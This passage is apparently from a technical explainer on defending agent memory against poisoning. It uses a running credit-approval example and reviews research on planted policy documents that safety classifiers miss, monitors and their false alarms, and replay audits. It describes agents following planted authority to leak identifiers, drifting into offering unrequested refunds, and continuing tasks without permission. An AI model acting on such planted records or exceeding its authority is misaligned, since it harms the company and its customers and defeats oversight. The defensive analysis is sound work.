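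They then ran the agents with and without each document. In the main model, gpt-oss-20b, 65 of the 70 documents raised the share of outputs containing a prohibited identifier, by an average of 69 percentage points. The researchers excluded the other five because the model already disclosed as much as it could even without them. In four other models, the average rise was between 51 and 64 points.

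Four classifiers checked each planted document when it was uploaded and when an agent retrieved it, and they also checked the resulting report. AprielGuard is the only one whose developers trained it specifically to recognise memory poisoning. The figures are the percentage of checks in which each classifier raised an alarm:

| Classifier | At upload | At retrieval | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
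| AprielGuard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| WildGuard | 14.3 | 0 to 4.5, depending on the search | 30 |

The paper's abstract reports a stronger result, that four classifiers made no detections in 510 checks. The body reports 508 checks, all by AprielGuard, with 340 on the 70 documents and 168 in a longer experiment. Granite Guardian also raised no alarms on the 70 documents, but the other two classifiers did, so a company that ran all four would have received some warnings. WildGuard flagged ten of the documents at upload, but most of the alarms came only after the agents had written the report.

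Ahad and colleagues attribute the failures to the policy format. All four classifiers caught all ten examples modelled on two older attacks, MINJA and AgentPoison. When the researchers reduced five of their own documents to blunt commands without citations, WildGuard caught four. But AprielGuard and Granite Guardian caught only one each, so the policy format may explain only part of why those two missed the originals.

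Stricter screening can also fail, because a planted policy can use the same language as a real one. A-MemGuard, a defence that compares the judgements of several validators, blocked eight of ten genuine regulatory documents and still missed half of the planted ones.

### Approvals that cite a new authority

The agents' reasoning was much more revealing than the documents. The main model writes its reasoning in a separate field, which the classifiers did not read. In 59 of the 65 effective cases (91%), the agent cited the planted document in that field as its authority for including the identifier, and then included it. In the other six, the agent disclosed the identifier without citing the document. Some planted documents described the identifier only indirectly, and in half of those cases the agent worked out which one to include.

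An agent about to break a rule often needs something that appears to permit it, so its explanation is likely to cite a false authority. A company can keep a list of the policies and grants the agent has cited before and raise an alert the first time the agent cites something else, without having to judge whether the document sounds genuine. The credit agent normally cites the credit policy or a grant in the managers' register. If it approves a $750 credit because of a "priority customer directive" it has never cited before, someone can ask the directive's supposed owner whether it exists.

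The number of alerts depends on how often new authorities appear, not on how many requests the agent handles. Suppose the company issues four genuine policies a month and an attacker plants one false policy during the year. The company would receive 49 alerts, one of them for the false policy, which is a precision of 2%. But checking about one policy a week is manageable, and each check covers every later decision that cites the same document. The program could add new grants from the register automatically, so those wouldn't produce alerts.

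An alert at the first citation matters because the effect can develop quickly. In a longer experiment with 14 of the planted documents and four models, the share of outputs without a prohibited identifier had fallen to about 19% of its initial level by the fifth session and was still at that level after 20 sessions.

The program should identify documents by a number and a hash instead of a title, because an attacker can call a planted document "Credit policy, version 7". It also helps to make the agent enter the document's number in a fixed field. Otherwise, the agent might describe an old policy in new words and cause a false alarm.

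The 59 cases come only from runs with a planted document, so they don't show how often an agent cites unfamiliar documents in its ordinary work. An agent's stated reason may differ from the real cause of its decision, and some model providers don't release the full reasoning. The six decisions without a citation show that a monitor should not rely on explanations alone. The company could also raise an alert when a record first appears in the context of an exception, whether or not the agent mentions it. This would catch more false grants but also flag many harmless memories.

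### One record behind many decisions

A false policy can affect a whole company, so the same record may appear behind many different decisions. Ahad and colleagues built a monitor, which they call retrieval concentration monitoring, to look for this. Their three agents searched for different things, and a planted document had to appear in all three sets of results to have its full effect. The monitor gives each document m a score:

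WRC(m) = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ d(qᵢ, qⱼ) × I(m, qᵢ, qⱼ)

WRC stands for wide retrieval coverage, n is the number of searches, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different searches. The distance d is one minus the cosine similarity of the two searches, so it is larger when they are less alike. I equals 1 if both searches return the document and 0 otherwise, so a document that only one search returns scores zero.

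The planted documents scored between 1.48 and 1.54, and all the genuine ones scored zero. With three searches, the formula as printed cannot exceed 1.5, so the researchers may have scaled the scores differently. A simple change of scale would not affect the ranking. The monitor's AUC (area under the curve) was 1.000, meaning that it ranked every planted document above every genuine one. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

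Ahad and colleagues also tried to evade the monitor by rewriting five planted documents in five ways each. Of the 25 versions, 11 scored below the alarm threshold, but all 11 no longer worked as attacks. They acknowledge that an attacker could instead plant several narrow documents, one for each agent, and keep every score low.

The perfect AUC depends heavily on the documents tested. The planted ones were written to match all three searches, and none of the genuine ones matched more than one. But real companies have policies that apply to everyone. The credit policy, for example, is relevant to all 2,000 weekly requests and would probably top any ranking of this kind, while the note about customer E would be retrieved mainly for one customer.

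For approvals, it would be more useful to calculate how often the agent makes an exception when a particular record is in its context. With the planted note producing 12 exceptions a week, the figures might look like this:

| Record in the context | Requests | Exceptions | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit policy | 2,000 | 52 | 2.6% |
| Customer A's genuine standing arrangement | 20 | 4 | 20% |
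| Planted note about customer E | 20 | 12 | 60% |

This measure separates the note from the general credit policy, but A's arrangement also has a high rate because it exists to permit exceptions. The register would show that a manager had agreed to the arrangement. A genuine new policy that relaxed the limit for everyone would also have a high rate until the company updated the rule in its checking program.

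A high rate also doesn't prove that the record caused the exceptions. If the agent retrieves E's postal address with every request from E, the address will have the same 60% rate as the note. The measure can narrow the list of suspect records, but somebody still has to test them.

### A detector that looked for a memory lookup

The order of an agent's actions at first seemed to give a much clearer signal. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) describes a detector that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of 0.99. The paper appeared in June 2026, and a later revision kept that result but withdrew the claim that a company could use the detector.

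In the attack, a document contains a false rule about where the agent must send its email, and the agent saves the rule in memory. When a user asks the agent to send an ordinary email in a later session, it looks up the rule and sends the message to the attacker's address. Looking up a memory and sending an email are separate tool calls, so both appear in the log in that order. Leong's detector used only the names, order and number of these calls, not the message text or the recipient's address.

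Leong analysed 2,520 runs of this attack, covering nine open models under seven defence conditions. The attack succeeded in 1,919 runs and failed in 601. A single rule that flagged any session where a memory lookup came before an email caught 1,879 of the successes (97.9%) and also flagged 40 of the failures (6.7%). The full detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used 19 features of the sequence and raised the AUC from the rule's 0.956 to 0.99.

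#### What happened with ordinary email

All 601 failures came from sessions with a planted memory, so Leong also ran 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models. In these, the agents had to send colleagues a status email, and their memories held only facts such as meeting times, deadlines and contact details. The detector flagged 24.7% of these sessions when looking up memories was optional and 57.6% when it was mandatory. An earlier version of the paper gave 52.6% for the mandatory case.

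The detector was in effect applying only the single rule, because it flagged every harmless session in which a lookup came before an email and no other harmless sessions. Its false-positive rate therefore depended mostly on how often the model checked its memory before sending the email. The rate was between 76% and 100% for models that usually checked first, and zero for models that didn't check. A company normally wants its agents to check their memory, so this detector would produce the most false alarms for agents that work as intended.

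The earlier version suggested filtering by the sequence first, then checking whether the recipient was outside the company. This combination looked promising because every harmless email in the first test went to a colleague. Leong then gave agents 200 legitimate tasks that required writing to a client, supplier or auditor. The agents sent 129 such emails, and the recipient check flagged all of them. Requiring both a prior lookup and an outside recipient still flagged 58, or 45%.

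The revision withdrew the suggestion. It also withdrew an evaluation on newer commercial models because the released code and data could not reproduce its numbers.

### How an AUC of 0.99 can go with a precision below 4%

AUC depends on which harmless cases the researcher chooses. Leong's AUC of 0.99 came from comparing successful attacks with failed ones, and in many failed attacks the agent never completed the sequence of looking up a memory and sending an email. The detector could therefore tell whether an attack had run to completion, which is a different task from distinguishing an attack from ordinary work.

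The effect is easy to calculate for the single rule. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of two shares, the attacks that it flags and the harmless cases that it leaves alone:

| Compared with successful attacks | Attacks flagged | Other cases not flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks | 97.9% | 93.3% | 0.96 |
| Ordinary sessions, lookup optional | 98% | 75.3% | 0.87 |
| Ordinary sessions, lookup mandatory | 98% | 42.4% | 0.70 |
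| Ordinary sessions of an agent that always looks first | 98% | 0% | 0.49 |

Leong reports the figures for the flagged sessions, and the last three AUCs follow from them. For an agent that always checks its memory before sending, the rule is no better than chance.

AUC is also unaffected by how rare attacks are, whereas precision depends heavily on it. If 1% of sessions contain a successful attack, the lowest false-positive rate, 24.7%, gives a precision of 3.85%, which Leong reports as the best case. At the higher rate of 57.6%, precision drops to 1.7%.

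Even if attacks were common, the 0.99 score would have another weakness. The 2,520 runs contained only 22 different combinations of the 19 features, so almost every run in the test data had an exact duplicate in the training data. Leong found that a table listing the usual outcome for each combination achieved the same AUC as the random forest. When Leong tested the detector only on combinations missing from its training data, its accuracy fell to 76.2%, the same as if it had labelled every run a successful attack.

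A company judging such a detector should therefore check which harmless cases it was tested on. These cases should include the legitimate work that most resembles an attack, such as emails to real clients or credits under real standing arrangements. Almost any detector for the credit agent would look good if the harmless cases were all requests below the limit.

### Memories that reach the agent without a lookup

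The log of tool calls won't show a lookup if the surrounding software inserts the memory into the prompt. Leong tested this with GPT-4.1 and an attack modelled on MINJA. The log contained a lookup that returned the planted record in all 80 successful attacks where the agent had to search its memory with a tool, but in none of the 141 successful attacks where the software inserted the record. Leong treats this result as preliminary because those 141 attacks came from only nine distinct combinations of task and wording.

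The log may still show the agent writing the false rule to memory. A detector that flagged any email sent after saving a memory caught 24 of 28 successful attacks without a lookup, but it also flagged 22 of 33 ordinary emails. When the software handled both writing and retrieval, neither detector caught any of 53 successful attacks.

One finding still held after the revision. When the agent could get the attacker's address only through a logged lookup, a lookup came first in all 289 successful attacks Leong examined. The agent then sent an email in 177 of them and shared a document in the other 112. If a company records every way that memories can reach the agent, finding no retrieval before a decision is good evidence that the decision did not depend on a stored record.

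A retrieval is much weaker evidence, because the agent may not have used what it retrieved. In one experiment, Leong put the false rule directly into the context and left only unrelated facts in memory. In 12 of the 40 successful attacks, the agent still looked something up before sending the email, so the log contained the suspicious sequence even though the lookup had not supplied the attacker's address.

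The earlier version of the paper had also claimed that agents stop looking up a rule once it is in their context. Leong tested this by keeping the rule in the context and changing only what was in memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro retrieved the rule from memory in all 108 trials where it was stored there, and in none of the 108 where it was not. The agents in the earlier experiments had not retrieved the rule because their memories had never contained it, not because they had chosen to skip the lookup.

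If the harness logs its own retrievals, as OpenTelemetry's format allows, they become visible again. But this doesn't prevent false alarms, because the credit agent also retrieves a memory before it approves a credit under a genuine standing arrangement. The retrieval log is more useful after another check has raised an alert. For customer E's $750 credit, it would give an investigator a short list of records to examine, including the planted note.

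## Testing whether a stored record caused the approval

The retrieval log shows which records the agent had in its context when it approved customer E's $750 credit. Suppose there were eight, including the planted note, E's postal address and a summary of an earlier fault. Any of them could have led to the approval, and so could the request itself. An investigator can test a record's influence with a counterfactual replay, which runs the decision again with that record removed or neutralised to see whether the agent still approves.

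Reading the logs is often not enough to tell whether a stored record caused an approval. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* that when two possible causes would leave identical observations, no analysis of those observations can do better than guess between them. Ahad and colleagues took 64 failures, all caused by a planted policy document, and tested three automated methods that identify causes from logs. The first method attributed all 64 failures to the model. The second attributed 32 to the model and 32 to memory, and the third gave no clear answer for any of them. A company that relied on the first method might retrain its model and leave the document in the store.

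### Running the decision again

The procedure for the credit agent is:

1. Restore everything as it was just before the decision, including the request, the instructions, the eight records, earlier tool results, and the model and its settings. Connect the agent to a test copy of the billing system so that no replay issues a real credit.
2. Run the unchanged decision ten times. If the agent rarely approves the credit, the replay has not reproduced the event and can't identify its cause.
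3. Neutralise one record and keep everything else the same.
4. Run this version ten times and compare the approval rates.
5. Put the record back and repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next one.

The results might look like this:

| Version | Approvals in ten runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 |
| Planted note neutralised | 1 |
| Postal address neutralised | 10 |

The note raises the approval rate from 10% to 100%, while the address has no effect. The replay therefore distinguishes two records that had the same exception rate. The address is also a control, because a large change after neutralising it would suggest a problem with the replay. Zou and colleagues used a similar control. They measured how much false memories increased the share of a task's requirements that agents failed to meet. Removing the false detail reduced that increase by 34 percentage points, while removing an irrelevant detail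 reduced it by 2 points.

To neutralise a record, the investigator replaces it with a version, such as "Customer E has requested credits", that omits the suspect claim. If the investigator instead deletes the record and lets the agent search its memory again, the agent may retrieve another record in its place. That test helps predict what the agent would do if the company deleted the record, but it does not isolate the record's effect on the original decision.

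To keep everything else the same, Zou and colleagues require that test runs share no memory, database or cache, because one run could otherwise affect the next. For example, the credit agent might save its first replayed approval and rely on it in the second run. They also remove the planted content from every other place where the agent could find it, such as the inbox and the tool log. If the credit agent can still open the email that the note came from, it may keep approving after the investigator neutralises the note, and the note will wrongly appear harmless. If the provider has retired the model, the company can test only a newer one, which may react differently to the same note.

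### Why one run of each version is not enough

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same context can lead to different decisions. In the example, the agent approves the credit once in ten runs even without the note. An investigator who ran each version once would have a 10% chance of seeing two approvals and concluding that the note had no effect.

A single pair of runs can also make a harmless record look like the cause of the approval. If the agent approves a borderline request half the time regardless of what its memory contains, there is a 25% chance that it will approve with the record and refuse without it.

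Ten runs of each version make such a coincidence very unlikely. There were 11 approvals in the 20 runs with and without the note. If the note made no difference, those approvals would be spread at random over the two versions, and the probability that all ten runs with the note would be among them is

P = C(10, 10) × C(10, 1) / C(20, 11) = 10 / 167,960 ≈ 0.00006

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The result would occur by chance about once in 17,000 tests. If all eight records are tested, the probability that at least one would show such a pattern by chance is at most about one in 2,100.

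Ten runs are too few to reliably detect a small effect. If the agent approved in all ten runs with a record and eight of ten without it, a difference at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the approval rate. One approval in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so an investigator who needs a precise figure has to run many more replays.

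### A test on planted policy documents

Ahad and colleagues tried one-at-a-time removal on their planted policy documents and called it counterfactual composition testing. Their program first runs the agents several times and checks whether most of the outputs contain a prohibited identifier. If they do, the program removes one document and runs the agents again, restoring each document before removing the next. It starts with the documents the agents retrieve most often and stops at the first whose removal ends the violation.

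The researchers tested 25 scenarios with a planted document and 14 without one. The program found the planted document in 21 of the 25. The researchers excluded one of the other four because the violation did not recur in the initial check, and they reported a detection rate of 87.5% (21 of 24). The program raised no false alarms in the 14 clean scenarios. RAGForensics, a tool that looks for planted documents by their content, found none of the 25.

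The three remaining failures all involved health records and gpt-oss-20b. The model continued to include the identifiers after the program had removed the planted document, apparently because it inferred them from clinical vocabulary in other stored text. The document could cause the violation, but removing it did not prevent the violation because the model could produce the same output without it.

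These figures come from the last of six runs, the first to meet all three targets for detection, false alarms and statistical significance. The researchers changed the test between runs. Detection ranged from 76% to 84% of all 25 scenarios, and two of the earlier runs had one false alarm each. Detection rose from 76% to 84% after the first run, partly because the researchers replaced single trials for one model with a majority vote over three. The false-alarm rate remains uncertain because the test had so few clean scenarios.

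### Copies and fragments

Removing one record at a time can miss the cause of an approval even if the model behaves the same way in every run. Suppose the store contains two copies of the note about customer E, and either is enough to make the agent approve. If only one copy is removed, the agent still approves because of the other, so testing each in turn wrongly suggests that neither caused the approval. The second copy could be an approval that the agent saved after relying on the first.

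Several records can also together cause an approval that none of them could cause alone. For example, one record might state that E belongs to the company's spring group of customers, and another that the finance director has approved the spring group's credits. Together they appear to authorise E's new request, even if the second record is a true remark about credits the company has already paid.

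If the agent needs both fragments, neutralising either one stops the approvals. Each record then seems fully responsible in the replay, although both look harmless and neither has any effect alone. An investigator who doesn't consider them together may dismiss the result as an error. If there are three fragments and any two are enough, neutralising only one doesn't stop the approvals.

The table shows the approvals in ten runs that an investigator might see in each case:

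| Records in the replay | Two copies, either sufficient | Two fragments, both needed | Three fragments, any two sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suspect records | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All except one | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only one | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Attackers can deliberately use fragments. *DriftGuard* cites an attack called MemCollusion that assembles individually harmless pieces into a harmful combination. The paper also acknowledges that its replays, which change one record at a time, don't capture interactions between records.

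### Removing records in groups

A good first step is to neutralise all eight records at once. If the agent still approves the credit, the cause is elsewhere, perhaps in the request or in a rule that dropped out of the context. If the approvals stop, the investigator can restore each record alone. Restoring either copy of the note would bring the approvals back, exposing the duplication that removing one record at a time did not reveal.

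With eight records and ten runs of each version, the unchanged decision and the version without any records take 20 runs. Removing one record at a time takes another 80, and restoring one at a time takes 80 more, for a total of 180. These tests would still miss a case in which any two of three fragments are enough to cause the approval. Neutralising every pair would find it, but eight records form 28 pairs, which would need 280 more runs.

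Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Eight records have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, or 2,560 runs at ten runs each, and 20 records have more than a million combinations. Ahad and colleagues point out this exponential growth and suggest testing the most likely groups first. Provenance data can help the investigator choose those groups. For example, if three of the eight records came from the same email, the investigator can neutralise all three together.

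The investigator can also remove records cumulatively. The investigator neutralises the first record, keeps it neutralised if the approvals continue, and restores it if they stop. Repeating this for all eight records takes 80 runs and leaves a small set that is enough to produce the approval. If there were two copies of the note, one would remain in the set. Removing that copy and starting again would reveal the other.

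This shortcut is reliable only if removing a record never makes the agent more willing to approve. That condition fails if a genuine record contains a caution, such as a manager's remark that E's recent requests need careful checking. The shortcut also finds only one sufficient set at a time, so the investigator should neutralise every record found so far and check that the approvals have stopped.

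### Combining replay with a search for contradictions

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, add a second kind of evidence because replay may miss records that support one another. Their audit begins after somebody has identified harmful decisions. For each decision, it removes one retrieved record from the store, lets the agent search and answer again, and calculates

I(m) = h(original decision) − h(decision without m)

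Here m is the record, and h is 1 for a harmful decision and 0 otherwise. The audit adds up each record's scores over all the harmful decisions. For the credit agent, h could be 1 whenever the agent approves a large credit that has no matching grant in the managers' register.

The second score measures how strongly a record contradicts other records on similar subjects:

A(m) = Σ w(m, n) × sim(m, n)

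The sum covers the records n that are closest to m in meaning. A language model trained to recognise contradictions computes w, and sim measures how similar m and n are. The audit converts the replay and contradiction scores to a common scale, weights them 0.6 and 0.4, and removes the records with the highest combined scores.

Tan and colleagues tested this on memories poisoned with MINJA. In one task, the agent answered multiple-choice questions, and the planted records made it choose a wrong label whenever a question contained the word "food". In the other, a shopping agent bought a particular brand's product when a customer asked for a toothbrush. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before the audit and after it had removed the suspect records:

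| Task and model | Before | After, replay only | After, contradiction only | After, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70 | 32 | 46 | 0 |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 34 | 32 | 0 |
| Questions, DeepSeek-V3 | 70 | 28 | 49 | 10 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83 | 48 | 47 | 0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 46 | 45 | 0 |
| Shopping, DeepSeek-V3 | 80 | 46 | 50 | 0 |

Neither score was enough alone, but combining them stopped nearly all the attacks. Deleting the same number of records at random left attack success rates between 49% and 87%, so the improvement did not come simply from having fewer records.

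The result depends heavily on the 0.6 weight. When Tan and colleagues changed it to 0.4 or 0.8, between 19% and 40% of attacks still succeeded. A company would not know the best weight for its own agent in advance, and the models in the study are now old.

The audit also stopped working when planted records made up about a quarter of the store. In the shopping task, it prevented every attack when 15% of the records were planted. At 24%, between 80% and 87% of attacks succeeded after the audit, about as many as before it. The question task showed a similar change as the planted share rose from 20% to 25%. Tan and colleagues explain that removing one planted record has little effect when others support the same behaviour, and that planted records no longer look unusual once they agree with one another.

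The credit agent retrieves only a few records for each request, so a handful of copies about customer E could make up most of what it reads about E while remaining a tiny share of the company's memory store. The audit could then fail for E long before copies made up 25% of the whole store, which would be a very large attack.

The contradiction score is particularly weak at identifying false grants. Customer A's genuine arrangement and the planted note about E both conflict with the general sign-off rule, so the audit might treat both as suspicious. Replay, however, would count against A's arrangement only if the company had wrongly marked one of A's credits as harmful.

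### Predicting the effect before the agent acts

Replaying a decision for every record in the context would delay each approval too much. *DriftGuard* avoids this by running the replays in advance and using the results to train a model that predicts a record's effect. The preparation has four steps:

1. Restore the agent's recorded state just before an action and let it continue to the end of the task.
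2. Return to the same state, neutralise one retrieved record, and let the agent continue again. Both versions start with the same tools, data and random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. GPT-5.6 Sol writes the neutralised record.
3. Compare the two versions and note which of four events occurred.
4. Do this three times for each record and keep an event only if it occurred in at least two of the three comparisons.

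The four events make up what the researchers call the memory drift score:

| Event | Counts when neutralising the record | Possible example for the credit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action change | Changes the tool, its arguments or the order of steps | The agent sends the request to a manager instead of issuing the credit |
| Attack removal | Makes a successful attack fail | The attacker no longer gets the credit |
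| Violation removal | Prevents a breach of the rules | The agent no longer skips the sign-off |
| Task recovery | Lets a legitimate task succeed that had failed | The agent pays the right customer instead of the wrong one |

The last three events count toward the score in only one direction. If neutralising a record causes a violation, for example, that doesn't count as evidence against the record.

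Majority voting makes the labels more reliable, but it can miss weaker effects. Suppose a note raised the approval rate from 10% to 40%. If runs are independent, a comparison would produce an approval with the note and a refusal without it 36% of the time. A majority vote requires that result in at least two of three comparisons, which would happen only about 30% of the time, so the note would usually not be labeled as removing a violation. An investigator who compared approval rates over enough runs would see the difference.

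The researchers used these labels to train Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, to estimate the probability of each event. The model receives the task, the earlier steps, the record in question and the other retrieved records, but not the agent's planned action or anything that happens afterwards. The record's risk score is the highest of the four probabilities. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the record before the agent reads it.

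#### Detection, false alarms and delay

The researchers tested the scorer on agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemma 4 12B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna when the scorer and Claude Opus 5, which received labelled examples, each flagged 10% of the records that had no effect. The precision figures follow from the other columns:

| Benchmark | Records with an effect | Caught by the trained scorer | Caught by Claude Opus 5 | Scorer's precision |
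|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA, clinical tasks | 6% | 67% | 53% | 31% |
| AgentPoison, planning for self-driving cars | 11% | 73% | 56% | 46% |
| MPBench, six classes of attack | 4% | 55% | 40% | 19% |

With the other two agents, the scorer caught between 48% and 66% of the records that had an effect. It performed better than a much larger general model but still missed many harmful records. Its performance fell when the researchers withheld the agent's earlier steps, which supports the idea that a record's risk depends on the task and can't be judged from its text alone.

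A false-positive rate of 10% would be far too high for the credit agent's ordinary work. If each of its 2,000 weekly requests retrieved eight records, the scorer would examine 16,000 records and wrongly flag about 1,600. The planted note would appear in only 20 requests. The company could reduce alerts by scoring only the records retrieved for credits above the limit, or by raising the threshold, though it would then miss more attacks.

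*DriftGuard* also reports results for automatic rewriting against three attacks on three further benchmarks. Rewriting reduced the attack success rate from between 20% and 77%, depending on the attack and benchmark, to between 3% and 6%, and the agents completed more legitimate tasks. The results don't include a separate false-positive rate for the thresholds used, so they don't show how many harmless records the system rewrote. For the credit agent, rewriting a genuine standing arrangement could make it refuse a credit that a manager had authorised.

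Across 100 tasks, the defence added an average of 1.5 seconds per task, compared with 6.2 seconds for A-MemGuard. Running the replays directly took roughly 20 times as long as using the trained scorer and rewriting the flagged records. Rewriting took most of the 1.5 seconds, so a company that only wanted an alert could get it sooner.

The scorer may sometimes recognise duplicate records, even though its training replays changed only one record at a time. In one published example, three of the four records an agent retrieved were planted to make it use a false transaction number. Neutralising just one would probably not have stopped the agent from using that number, but the scorer flagged all three. This is a single example selected by the researchers, so it doesn't show how often the scorer would catch duplicates.

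Rewriting may also work less well on a plain false statement. GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions are to remove harmful directions and preserve benign facts. The planted note contains no direction, so the model could keep it as a benign fact. For replays of approvals, requiring the neutralised version to omit any claim of permission would be safer.

### A true record can produce the same result

A replay can show that a record caused an approval, but not whether the permission in the record was genuine. Suppose the investigator replays customer A's $800 credit, and the agent approves it ten times with A's standing arrangement in the context and once without it. These are the same results as for the planted note about E, even though a manager really did agree to A's arrangement.

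A genuine new policy would pass the same test. If the company raised the limit from $500 to $1,000, the agent would approve a $750 credit with the new policy in its context and usually refuse or escalate the credit without that policy. An investigator who treated every influential record as poisoned would remove the policy and make the agent follow an outdated rule.

The published tests avoid this problem because the researchers already knew which outcomes were harmful. Ahad and colleagues looked for identifiers that the rules prohibited, Tan and colleagues for wrong answers and redirected purchases, and the benchmarks in *DriftGuard* specified what counted as an attack or violation. A company investigating an approval often doesn't know whether it was wrong. Once replay has identified the record that caused the approval, someone still has to check the supposed permission against the grant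 register or ask the manager named in the record.

A replay that shows no effect doesn't prove that a record is genuine either. If E had asked for a $300 credit, which needs no sign-off, the agent would probably have approved it with or without the planted note. The note would appear harmless in that replay but could still cause an improper approval the next time E asked for more than $500.

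## Telling poisoning from legitimate change

A replay can identify the record that led the agent to approve a credit, but the investigator still has to find out whether the approval was wrong. Exception counts and unfamiliar authorities don't show this either, because any of these signals can come from an ordinary business change or from a fault that involves no false permission.

### Innocent causes of the same signals

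Six ordinary changes could set off the credit agent's alarms:

| Change | Effect on the signals | Where to look for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | The agent cites a new document and approves credits that the old rule would have sent to a manager | The policy owner's published version and its date |
| Delegated power | Grants come from an unfamiliar issuer, such as a deputy covering for a manager on leave | The manager's record of the delegation |
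| Learned user preference | One customer's requests get different treatment because of a memory | The customer's own messages |
| Seasonal demand | Many customers ask for large credits at once | The same weeks in earlier years, or the fault log |
| Changed customer mix | The total rises, but existing customers' rates stay the same | Sales records |
| New model or prompt | Decisions change for many customers on the same day | The log of software releases |

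A change in the customer mix can easily look like a change in the agent. Suppose the company signs five large customers, who each make 20 requests and receive an average of four legitimate exceptions a week. Weekly exceptions rise from 40 to 60 and the exception rate rises from 2% to about 2.9%, even though the agent treats existing customers as before.

Changed demand can also mislead researchers. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on a mailbox from the energy company Enron, with 1,867 messages from the 20 months up to August 2001. Enron was approaching collapse, so the mail became more frequent and more sensitive. The agent's violations, such as leaks of private information, increased over time. Violations by an agent without memory also increased, so the trend did not show that memory was the cause.

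The credit company can make the same comparison with its second, memory-free agent. Suppose a network failure raises the main agent's exceptions from 40 to 90 and the second agent's from 38 to 87. The gap grows only from two to three, so nearly all of the rise comes from the requests.

Exceptions that begin on the day a new model is released need more care, because the new model may be acting on an old note that the previous model ignored. The release would seem to explain the exceptions, but they would not occur without the note. If so, they would stop when the new model is run with an empty memory.

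### Harmless memories that weaken caution

Some faults are not poisoning, because nobody planted anything and the stored records may all be true. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested whether harmless memories can make an agent less careful. They saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and ran the same 40 requests with each copy, so different requests could not explain the results. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent behaved safely without its memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a retrieved record.

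In two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, the rate of such violations generally rose as memories accumulated. It reached 30% to 50% for designs that search widely through old records, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for one that favours recent messages. The stress test used requests prone to violations, so rates should be lower in ordinary work.

One of their examples is close to a false grant, because the agent's summary extended two genuine permissions to people they did not cover. Two emails authorised severance pay of £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. The agent summarised these as a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff, and when a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000. In another example, the memory was accurate, but the agent gave an internal figure to an outside committee.

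An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its successes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe a service agent that associates refunds with good ratings and starts to offer refunds nobody requested. They gave seven models invented histories of actions and feedback in 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models of the time chose the action with the best past ratings even though it harmed the user or the company. In a separate test, a coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first and 54.4% after it had drawn lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks.

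Memory does not always make agents less careful, however. In *TAME*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) let agents build memories from harmless tasks and told them only whether each answer was correct. With one memory method, GPT-5.2's compliance with safety and privacy standards fell from 75.8% to 58.1% on tool-use tasks but hardly changed on coding tasks. With another method, its score on science tasks rose from 71.4% to 78.2%. When Ahad and colleagues let memories accumulate without a planted document, their agents became slightly safer on average. A company therefore cannot estimate its own agent's drift from a published average.

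Stored preferences can affect decisions they should have no bearing on. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored traits such as impatience or cost-consciousness and checked whether they changed the values that agents entered into tools for unrelated tasks. Across eight models, the values got worse at a rate of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. They repeatedly refined the 105 scenarios as a stress test, so these rates are likely to be higher than in normal use. A true memory that customer E dislikes waiting could be enough to make the credit agent skip a sign-off. The memory contains no permission, so a search for false grants would not find it.

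Gradual drift may also leave no single record to find. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift from biased experience as having no distinct payload or trigger. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a cluster of slightly biased memories may change an agent's behaviour long before a classifier flags any one of them. Replays that neutralise one memory at a time would then reveal no cause, although emptying the whole store would restore the agent's caution. To tell drift from a planted note, the company can run the same test requests on each saved copy of the memory. A planted note should cause a sudden rise in approvals at the first copy that contains it, whereas drift should cause a slow rise across copies.

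A slow rise does not rule out poisoning. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an attack that hides false records of past successes in ordinary documentation. The agent treats them as trusted examples and imitates them, without receiving an openly harmful instruction. According to Ahad and colleagues, about ten such records in a store of 110 accounted for roughly 48% of what the agent retrieved. Their effect on behaviour could look like the drift that Shao and colleagues found, but their provenance differs because they came from a document someone else wrote.

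### A clean history and a model that exceeds its authority

A flaw in the model can also cause an anomalous approval. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests found, among other problems, that the model could continue a task without asking the user's permission, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. An agent running on such a model might approve a large credit even if its memory contained nothing false. In the tests by Cerruti and colleagues, the executors also carried out some unauthorized requests after reading the complete, correct messages.

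Deleting memories would not help in such a case. The company would lose useful records, and the improper approvals would continue.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate a true grant from a false one

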